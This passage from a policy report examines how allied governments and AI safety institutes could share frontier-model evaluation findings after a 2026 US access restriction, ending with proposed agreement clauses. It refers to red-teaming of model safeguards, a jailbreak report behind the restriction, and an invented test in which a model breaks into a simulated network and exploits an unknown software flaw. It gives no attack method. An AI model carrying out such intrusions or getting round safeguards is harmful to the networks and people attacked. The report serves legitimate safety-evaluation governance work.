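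UK AISI had access to Fable 5 before the launch, when it helped to attack the model's safeguards. The order's wording would have barred the institute's foreign staff, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) lists foreign safety institutes among those affected. But neither Anthropic nor UK AISI appears to have confirmed that the institute's testers were cut off, or for how long. The testers were using Mythos 5 by 25 July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, so any interruption lasted about six weeks at most.

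There is better evidence that allied cyber defenders lost access. Chatham House notes that the ban covered defenders from international partners, and Axios reports that the shutdown "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities. After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost it within days.

The practical harm is harder to judge. American defenders also lost access to Mythos 5 until 26 June. Partners who had the older Mythos Preview presumably kept it, since Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models. No public account describes an attack that succeeded because an ally lacked Mythos 5. Public sources also do not show whether government agencies in Australia, Canada or New Zealand had been using the model.

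The partial release gave American companies priority over allied governments. A British employee of an approved American company could use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, but a British government agency outside the annex could not. An earlier case may have made officials wary of foreign partners. Semafor reports American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

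Ending the controls did not immediately restore allied access to Mythos 5. On 30 June Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but it was still coordinating with the US government on when its international partners could have the model. The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, began testing it only in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

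#### Checking a finding without the model

The order arose from an evaluation finding, Amazon's report on the jailbreak. If the US government had sent that report to UK AISI on 13 June, the institute could have run Amazon's prompts on GPT-5.5, which was still available, and confirmed that a weaker model found the same flaws. The institute's own records from before the launch would have helped it judge how unusual the technique was.

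Without access to Fable 5, the institute could not have reproduced the jailbreak, looked for a more dangerous variation, or tested two weeks later whether the new filter worked. CAISI could do all three, so Britain would have had to accept the American judgment or wait. An agreement to share findings does not guarantee access to the models needed to check them.

### Allied reaction and the argument about dependence

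Officials in Europe and other allied countries were frustrated that their access now depended on decisions in Washington. The State of AI records that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode before the June G7 summit as a warning about relying too heavily on American technology. Attempts at the summit to negotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced AI produced no public agreement.

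Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argued that keeping models from allied institutes does not make the United States readier for an AI crisis, because it weakens the evidence and cooperation that governments would need. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, objected that the US government was deciding who may use a model on criteria that outsiders cannot see. It contrasted this with the EU, whose AI Office has published legal powers to demand access for evaluations. Those powers would not have overridden a US export ban, but companies and other governments can at least see from them what to expect.

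The most detailed allied response came from Australia. *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant 2026), a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, calls the June order the clearest demonstration that Washington can restrict Australia's access to frontier models. Merchant argues that Australia cannot avoid this dependence by building its own models. One estimate puts the cost of frontier development at about US$500 billion, while the most detailed Australian proposal would spend at most A$5 billion. Keeping a copy of an American model on Australian computers would protect against a sudden cut-off, but the copy would fall behind as new versions came out.

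Merchant proposes that Australia instead negotiate firmer terms. The US government would recognise Australia as exempt from export controls on frontier models, on the same basis of trust as the AUKUS exemption. Under separate agreements, AI companies would promise Australia timely access to new models. In return, Australia would offer things the United States needs, including processed minerals, sites for data centres, and specialist evaluations of national security risks. Australia could also lead a Five Eyes programme to test the cyber risks of major open-source models.

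This would improve on Australia's present position, but Merchant may overstate what the June order proved about the law. The report treats the order as confirming that the United States can legally restrict access by nationality, which Mayer Brown and the members of Congress questioned.

An exemption would also have limits. Since Anthropic could not identify foreign users in June, it might have shut Fable 5 down for everyone even if Australians had been exempt. A named institute with its own secure connection would have been much easier to exempt than the public. The US government could also withdraw any exemption it granted. Merchant accepts that an agreement lasts only while both sides have an interest in it, which is why the report strongly emphasises what Australia can offer.

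### GPT-5.6 and access since June

The government soon restricted another model without using export law. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small set of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American company to limit a model before its launch. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reports that both sides considered the model "on par" with Mythos.

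OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the first partners on 26 June, describing the limited release as a short-term step while it worked with the government on a repeatable process. It gave the government the partners' names but does not appear to have published them, so it is unclear whether any ally was included. UK AISI had used a version of the model in tests by early August, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

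A request of this kind may be harder for an ally to deal with than a formal order, because there is no licence to apply for and no legal text to challenge in court. The government's role in choosing partners also grew. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI need the administration's approval to add members to their restricted cyber programmes. The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this.

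British access recovered over the summer. In an early August interview with Reuters, reported by Sandle, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said UK AISI had early access to almost every frontier model. Within weeks, access had become uneven. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, from UK AISI, but OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before launch that month.

Stan reports that the White House's September request about British testers came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also helped to restrict GPT-5.6. The October reversal let companies share models with UK AISI again but did not require them to. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

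No US rule or agreement published by early December 2026 appears to guarantee any ally access to a frontier model. In August the administration was finalising its own pre-release review of models, and TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether the details would become public. The review was to cover only closed models, so it would not affect allied tests of open-weight models such as Kimi K3.

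## The precedents compared with the needs of AI evaluation sharing

Even if Britain could count on testing American models, it would still have to decide what to tell its allies about them. TTCP, AUKUS and the civil institutes have different rules, and some of the gaps appear only when a country tries to share a particular finding under them.

### An invented finding

In an invented example, an American AI developer gives UK AISI a model to test five weeks before its release. With its safeguards switched off, the model completes a simulated attack on a company network in 9 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for the developer's previous model. The institute concludes that the new model can break into a weakly defended company network without human help.

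The conclusion is two sentences long. The scores come with the test conditions, such as the token limit. The methods include a simulated network, which the NCSC helped design from weaknesses in real British systems, and a private tool the company supplied for running the model. The transcripts record every step of the attacks. In one, the model exploits a previously unknown flaw in remote-access software that thousands of companies use.

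An evaluation could realistically use a company's private tools. The UK AI Security Institute has credited Anthropic and OpenAI with providing "non-public tooling and safeguard details" for its evaluations.

Under TTCP-style rules, Britain's Ministry of Defence would have to introduce the finding because UK AISI is not a defence body, though TTCP does allow employees of a member's wider government to take part in its activities. Britain ran the test alone, so the finding would be background information, which it could offer to the other four members in an information exchange. They could study the finding but would need Britain's written agreement to act on it. Britain would have to include that permission, since an ally that learns of a dangerous model will want to change its defences.

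If the members had planned a joint test in advance, the British results would have been national foreground information, and every contributing country could have used them for defence purposes without asking permission. An ally therefore gets more rights by joining before the test than by requesting the results afterwards.

An AUKUS-style arrangement would include only Australia and the United States. The Business Council of Australia's *Australia's AUKUS Pillar II Opportunity* (2025) lists information sharing as one of two "enablers" of Pillar II. However, the partners do not appear to have published general rules on what a recipient may do with a test result, so they would have to write some. The section 126.7 exemption would help only if part of the finding counted as American military data. The company's tool might count, but a pass rate almost certainly would not.

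The civil institutes could act fastest if the company's contract allowed it. But the published summaries of Britain's memoranda with the United States and Australia contain no rule on using a finding or passing it to others.

| Part | Arrangement | Who could receive it | Permitted use | Consent needed | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | TTCP-style | The other four governments | Study only, unless Britain agrees to more | Britain and the company | Whether a regulator may act on it |
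| Conclusion | AUKUS-style | Australian and US government bodies | Set by the partners for each project | Britain and the company | What those terms would be |
| Conclusion | Civil | US and Australian institutes | No published rule | Britain and the company | Whether they may tell their security agencies |
| Scores and conditions | TTCP-style | The other four governments | Study only, unless Britain agrees to more | Britain and the company | Whether the settings reveal company secrets |
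| Scores and conditions | AUKUS-style | Australian and US government bodies | Set by the partners for each project | Britain and the company | Whether the settings count as controlled technology |
| Scores and conditions | Civil | US and Australian institutes; perhaps the Network after release | No published rule | Britain and the company | How much the contract permits before release |
| Methods | TTCP-style | Cleared specialists in the other four countries | Running the test only if Britain agrees | Britain, including the NCSC, and the company | Whether the software needs a formal transfer |
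| Methods | AUKUS-style | Approved users in Australia and the US | Running the test, if the terms allow | Britain, including the NCSC, and the company | Whether the company's tool counts as military data |
| Methods | Civil | The two institutes, probably without the NCSC's design | No published rule | Britain, including the NCSC, and the company | Whether the recipient can store them securely |
| Transcripts | TTCP-style | A few cleared specialists | Defending networks, if Britain agrees | Britain, including the NCSC, and the company | When to tell the maker of the flawed software |
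| Transcripts | AUKUS-style | A few cleared specialists in Australia and the US | Set by the partners for each project | Britain, including the NCSC, and the company | Whether Britain would classify the attack details |
| Transcripts | Civil | Perhaps the US institute; probably nobody else before release | No published rule | Britain, including the NCSC, and the company | Whether the memoranda cover raw records at all |

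The company's consent matters in every row of the table. The US government has no formal say over the British conclusion unless that conclusion contains American government information or controlled technology. But Washington could prevent the test by asking the company to withhold the model, as it did in September 2026.

The flaw in the remote-access software has to be handled separately because the software's maker needs to know about it to fix it. Britain produced the finding alone, so under TTCP's rules it could release it without asking the other members, though it might still need the AI company's agreement. A joint test would have given allies more rights to the result, but every contributing country would then have to agree before a software maker outside the five countries could see it, which could delay the warning.

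### Ownership by companies

TTCP's rules assume that governments own what they exchange, or can obtain rights to it from their contractors. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found this to be a weak point even for ordinary military AI, because most American defence contracts leave the rights to data with the contractor. Governments can agree to exchange the data they own, but they depend on industry's willingness to share the rest.

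A frontier AI company has even more control. A ministry buying a sensor can demand rights to the test data as a condition of the purchase. UK AISI tests models by invitation, not as a buyer, so it has little to bargain with except the usefulness of its work.

TTCP's evaluation-only notice for commercially valuable reports gives their owners some protection. It excludes defence contractors, who can use ordinary TTCP reports, and bars governments from treating the material in a way that harms its owner's rights. This might reassure an AI company, since a contractor in an allied country could be a competitor. But the notice would also stop an ally from acting on a finding without further consent.

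Companies could benefit from some sharing of findings between governments. They will not want to supply the same information repeatedly or arrange access differently for each government, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). If Australia and Canada accepted the results of a British test, a company could avoid two more tests.

Companies also benefit from the tests themselves. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all were fixed before release. This explains why a company would work with one capable institute, but it is weaker evidence that the company would let the institute share its findings with others.

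### Speed and short-lived findings

In the invented example, the allies have five weeks before the model's release. A TTCP project arrangement usually takes 9 to 18 months, by which time the company might have replaced the model more than once. An information exchange needs no new agreement, so Britain could share the conclusion within days if the company consented. Scientists in the AUKUS trials exchanged models within hours, but their governments had settled the permissions beforehand.

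Intelligence channels are not always fast either. In *The Five Eyes Alliance Can't Afford to Stay Small*, Gallagher (2025) argues that the Five Eyes signals agencies share technical intelligence efficiently but not always rapidly. Gallagher notes that the agencies issued public guidance on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, in March 2024, after the group had broken into several critical networks. The example is not conclusive, since the agencies may have warned each other privately much earlier.

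Even a fast exchange can deliver an outdated result. If the company added a new filter in the fourth week, the British scores would still reflect the model's underlying ability, because they were measured without safeguards, but they would be a poor guide to what the public could do with it. An ally would need to know which version Britain tested and whether the company had changed it since. A report on a radar can remain useful for years, but Britain would have to keep updating a finding like this one.

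### Reciprocity when one member has the models

TTCP expects its members to exchange information of roughly equal value across the whole programme. They can do this because each member does its own defence research. But most leading frontier AI developers are in the United States, so the other members cannot offer access to comparable models in return for access to American ones.

Allies such as Australia can offer testing. Merchant argues that Australia's institute should concentrate on national security evaluations informed by intelligence about what adversaries can do. A broader institute would duplicate work that the United States can get elsewhere. The same reasoning could apply to Canada or New Zealand, although a very narrow institute might be less useful to its own government.

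TTCP's loose accounting of contributions would suit the sharing of AI evaluation findings better than a rule requiring one finding in return for another. Britain might contribute expert testers, and Australia knowledge of particular threats. But even loose accounting would not remove the American advantage, because the United States can interrupt the supply of models that allied institutes need to produce findings. In a TTCP sensor trial, by contrast, each country brings something it controls, and no other member can prevent Britain from testing a British sensor.

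### Regulation, public warnings and "defence purposes"

TTCP lets members use most shared results for defence purposes, which include national security and civil defence as well as military use. It is unclear which uses of an AI finding this would cover.

If Australia's cyber agency used the British finding to protect hospital networks, that would probably count as national security or civil defence, as would an order delaying the model's release on national security grounds. A consumer regulator that used the scores to fine the company would have a much weaker case. Use under a general AI safety law, such as the one Australia is considering for 2027, falls somewhere between these cases. Two governments could read the same definition differently, and the company might object to any regulatory use of information it had supplied voluntarily.

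Warnings are harder still, because the standard notice on a TTCP report allows use and circulation "only within the recipient Governments and their national defense Contractors". Any other disclosure requires written consent from all the governments named on the cover. Canada could need approval from the other four before it gave the details to a Canadian bank. If Britain had instead supplied the finding in an information exchange, Canada would need only Britain's consent.

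The civil memoranda have the opposite weakness, because their public terms do not limit recipients to using information for defence. An institute might therefore be free to advise a regulator or warn a hospital. But a company that cannot tell how an ally will use its information has good reason to refuse consent.

### Checking and publishing an ally's result

In the TTCP and AUKUS trials, scientists from several countries could watch the same vehicles and compare what happened. An ally that receives the British finding by secure email has to take more on trust. It can check the transcripts for mistakes, but it needs access to the model to find out whether a different test would give the same result.

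The test and evaluation agreements that Stanley-Lockman describes might help. By 2021 the United States had such agreements with 11 individual countries, and another with the other four TTCP members. They let governments test equipment together, send staff to work in each other's facilities, and pay per use for each other's test sites. Stanley-Lockman proposed using them to offer AI testing as a paid service, which would be quicker to arrange than a jointly funded test site.

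Under such an arrangement, Australian evaluators could come to London and run their own tests on the invented model through UK AISI's connection, though the company would still have to approve their access. They would take home their own scores, but not the company's tool or the British transcripts. Running their own tests would be a much better check than reading the British report, although a fault in UK AISI's setup could affect both sets of results.

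Stanley-Lockman also recognised that test results for deep learning systems hold only for the conditions tested, and that governments may withhold test data that reveals weaknesses in their own systems. The study suggests that partners decide beforehand which parts of their testing they are most willing to share.

Uneven sharing can cause problems even after a successful test. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* warns that differences in the AUKUS partners' data could make their systems behave differently under the same conditions, which would erode trust. Evaluators face a similar risk if one country reports only a score and another reports how it got the score. The International Network's guidance, as described by the UK AI Security Institute, therefore covers the settings used to generate a model's answers,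 the scoring criteria and the logs.

Publication lets people outside the partnership check the findings. The civil institutes have the best record, having published scores and limitations from several evaluations. TTCP published useful detail from its 2018 autonomy trial, but the AUKUS partners have released few performance results. In the invented example, UK AISI could publish the conclusion and scores once the model was on sale, but withhold the NCSC's network design and the attack on the remote-access software.

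### The case for allied channels

In August 2021, a month before AUKUS was announced, Stanley-Lockman made an early case that the Pentagon could begin cooperating on AI immediately through its existing agreements, staff exchanges and alliances, without lengthy negotiations over new ones. Stanley-Lockman singled out TTCP for the high degree of political trust among its members, and suggested that it could use their intelligence-sharing agreements to exchange sensitive data.

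Later events support part of this argument. TTCP's AI Strategic Challenge, a three-year programme already under way when the study appeared, held trials in Australia in 2023, and the AUKUS partners went on to exchange models and data. But Stanley-Lockman was writing about military AI, and argued that the existing routes were underused without claiming they were the best available.

With frontier models, the argument is strongest for the most sensitive material. UK AISI could not responsibly send the transcripts of the invented attack by ordinary email. The five countries already have networks for secret documents, staff with clearances and officials who have handled each other's secrets for years. Setting this up among ten members of the International Network could take a long time.

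Trust between intelligence agencies may help the civil institutes too. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up UK AISI, told CEPA that the institute's partnership with the US government was "very robust" because of Britain's place in the Five Eyes. The September request to keep new models from British testers suggests that this help is limited, since that trust did not protect the institute's access even for a few weeks.

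In *Allies and partners*, Scott and Pan (2026) propose using both routes. Their brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, urges the United States and Britain to share evaluation results with other countries through the International Network, and recommends the Five Eyes for similar exchanges. Governments would examine findings in real time on shared systems with encryption, access controls and a way to audit use, which would be faster than sending reports one by one. Scott and Pan do not specify which findings belong in which channel, and real-time access would be hard to reconcile with a company's right to approve each disclosure.

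### Objections to allied channels, and replies

#### Leaving out other capable governments

Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the EU belong to the International Network but not to TTCP or AUKUS. Excluding them would deprive the five TTCP countries of useful work. Singapore led part of the Network's largest published exercise, and the EU's AI Office, unlike UK AISI, has legal powers to demand access to models. Stanley-Lockman noticed a similar gap in 2021, when Australia and New Zealand were the only Indo-Pacific countries with test and evaluation agreements with the United States.

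Supporters of allied channels can reply that only the most sensitive parts need to stay inside, and that the wider group could have the conclusion and, after release, the scores. There is also some precedent for a broader defence forum in the AI Partnership for Defense, which Stanley-Lockman describes as an informal group of 16 countries that included Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but its discussions were then more about policy than about exchanging technical data. The reply is convincing only if the five countries commit to passing material on, because otherwise officials will find it easier to keep everything in the smaller group.

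#### Secrecy and undetected mistakes

Outside researchers cannot correct a test they have never seen. If the invented network contained a software fault that made attacks too easy, five governments might spend weeks preparing for a danger that Britain had overestimated. Secrecy could also hide a test's failure to detect a real danger.

One reply is to let independent experts with clearances check the work, and to publish as much as possible after release. Some specialists want such experts to check the classified tests that the White House ordered in June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) describes a project that calls for independent assessment as well as the government's own. A few cleared reviewers could probably catch an obvious software fault, but they would be a poor substitute for the hundreds of researchers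 who might examine a public test, particularly if the government chose the reviewers.

#### Dependence on Washington

A closer arrangement with the United States could leave allies more exposed when American policy changes. Scott and Pan reported on 1 June 2026 that other countries feared an American "kill switch" for AI systems. Eleven days later, the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to shut down two models. Giambertoni (2026) calls European scepticism about dependence "neither irrational nor hostile" in *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*.

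The dependence can extend to the computers that store allied secrets. Merchant notes that Amazon's cloud business will operate Australia's A$2 billion system for Top Secret data, due in 2027, and that Australia has no alternative at that classification. An Australian copy of a British finding could therefore be stored on American-controlled equipment.

Allies already depend on American models, with or without a sharing agreement. Refusing to join a channel would deprive them of findings without giving them a frontier developer of their own. They could also insist on controlling what they produce. A 2023 bill in Congress to create a Five Eyes working group on AI offers suitable wording. Under the bill, as Vincent (2023) reported in *New legislation seeks to help Five Eyes alliance jointly accelerate artificial intelligence*, the Pentagon would have sought to keep each country's data under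 that country's own export laws, outside the jurisdiction of the other four. Under the AUKUS exemption, by contrast, American controls extend to products that allies make with American data.

This reply only partly succeeds, because a clause like the one in the 2023 bill would help Britain keep control of its finding after the test but would not guarantee access to the next model.

### Proposals for sharing in tiers

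Several recent proposals would give different partners different amounts of information. The Lowy Institute's *AUKUS sees the sea. Not everyone will* describes this choice for maritime surveillance, where some countries might receive raw data, others only a finished assessment, and the rest nothing. An AI finding could be divided similarly, with the transcripts as the raw data.

Thurnherr's tiers, which start with the information, work well for separating a conclusion from a transcript but leave the choice of trusted allies open.

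Gallagher proposes that Japan and Germany join the Five Eyes in selected work on cyber security and AI, with no automatic access to other intelligence. They would have to accept mutual vetting and common rules on encryption and data. If the arrangement proved secure, it could lead to full membership. Gallagher acknowledges that every new participant adds some risk of a leak. Earlier groups, the Nine Eyes and Fourteen Eyes, had limited success because their members' privacy laws and classification rules differed. The plan would also leave out the EU's AI Office, since it offers membership to Germany rather than the EU.

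Governments have discussed tiered access to models as well as to findings. On 16 June 2026, Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) cited three diplomatic sources who said leaders were considering exempting a limited number of partners from the American ban. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reported that France's president, Emmanuel Macron, had discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive. The talks produced no public agreement. A trusted-partner scheme would help an ally make its own findings only if it included government testers as well as commercial users.

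Such a scheme would also need clear entry rules. The Federation of American Scientists project calls for the US government to publish its criteria for trusted partners under the June 2026 executive order. An excluded ally could then see whether it needed better security, a new law or something else. Published criteria would also make political favouritism easier to spot, though they would not prevent it.

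RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends a shared vocabulary and common access levels for outside evaluators. It also warns against letting security concerns obstruct tests that are critical to safety. Common levels could save time in the invented case, because UK AISI and the company could use an agreed term for what Australian testers may see instead of negotiating each permission separately.

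Some work on methods could be shared well beyond the allies. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) concludes that even rivals could work together on making evaluations more reliable, with little risk of advancing the most capable models. Cooperation on tests of offensive cyber abilities is riskier because those tests can require sensitive information. UK AISI could therefore widely share its general advice on scoring and repeat runs, but keep the design of the NCSC's network within a small group.

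### Clauses for a workable agreement

None of the existing arrangements contains all the terms that the invented finding would need. A workable agreement could combine the following clauses:

1. The testers label each part of a finding with its owner, its permitted uses and the consents needed to pass it on. TTCP's information categories show how useful this is, but they need an addition for companies that are neither governments nor contractors.

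2. Before testing starts, the company agrees which allied institutes may receive the conclusion and scores. The 2024 memorandum between Britain and the United States is subject to contracts, so a contract that forbids sharing can defeat its purpose. If a company refuses, the allies at least know in advance that they will have to find out another way.

3. Each government controls the findings it produces, except for material that belongs to someone else. The 2023 Five Eyes bill shows how to word this. The AUKUS exemption shows why it matters, because American control can follow data into an ally's own work.

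4. Recipients may use a finding to defend networks, regulate the model and warn people at risk. TTCP's definition of defence purposes leaves too much doubt about regulation, and its standard cover notice could delay a warning to a bank. The company may demand limits on regulatory use in return for its consent.

5. A duty officer in each country receives urgent conclusions within a fixed time, perhaps two working days. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach went to an inbox for public tips, and the news took more than a week to reach Australia's AI Safety Institute. A deadline for governments would not have made OpenAI report the breach sooner, so companies need a reporting duty too.

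6. Every score comes with the model version, the state of its safeguards, the token limit, the tools and the scoring method. It also comes with a note of who graded the test, because AI judges and human graders often disagreed in the International Network's 2025 exercise.

7. At least one other institute may repeat an important test, at the first institute's site if necessary. Without Fable 5, allies could not have checked the jailbreak behind the June 2026 order. The test and evaluation agreements that Stanley-Lockman describes offer a model for visiting testers.

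8. A government that restricts a model exempts the named institutes, or gives them notice and a reason. The June order and the September request both show the need for this. The United States could still break the promise, but its allies would have a specific commitment to cite, which they lacked in both cases.

9. The parties publish the conditions for joining each tier, and decide soon after a model's release what the wider International Network may receive. Japan joined one AUKUS undersea trial without joining the pact, so limited participation is possible. The agreement should avoid TTCP's rule for its own publications, under which a member that took no part in the work can block their release to outsiders.

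10. The parties publish a summary after release unless one of them objects in writing, and the producer of a finding may issue an urgent warning alone. A short public account of what a danger does not affect can prevent some of the speculation that followed the cryptography warning of December 2026.

11. The parties review the technical terms every six months, and each year they publish the number of requests, refusals and missed deadlines. The token limits in the Network's 2025 exercise would have been far too low for Claude Mythos Preview a year later. The yearly figures would let outsiders judge how well the agreement works, which they cannot do for TTCP.
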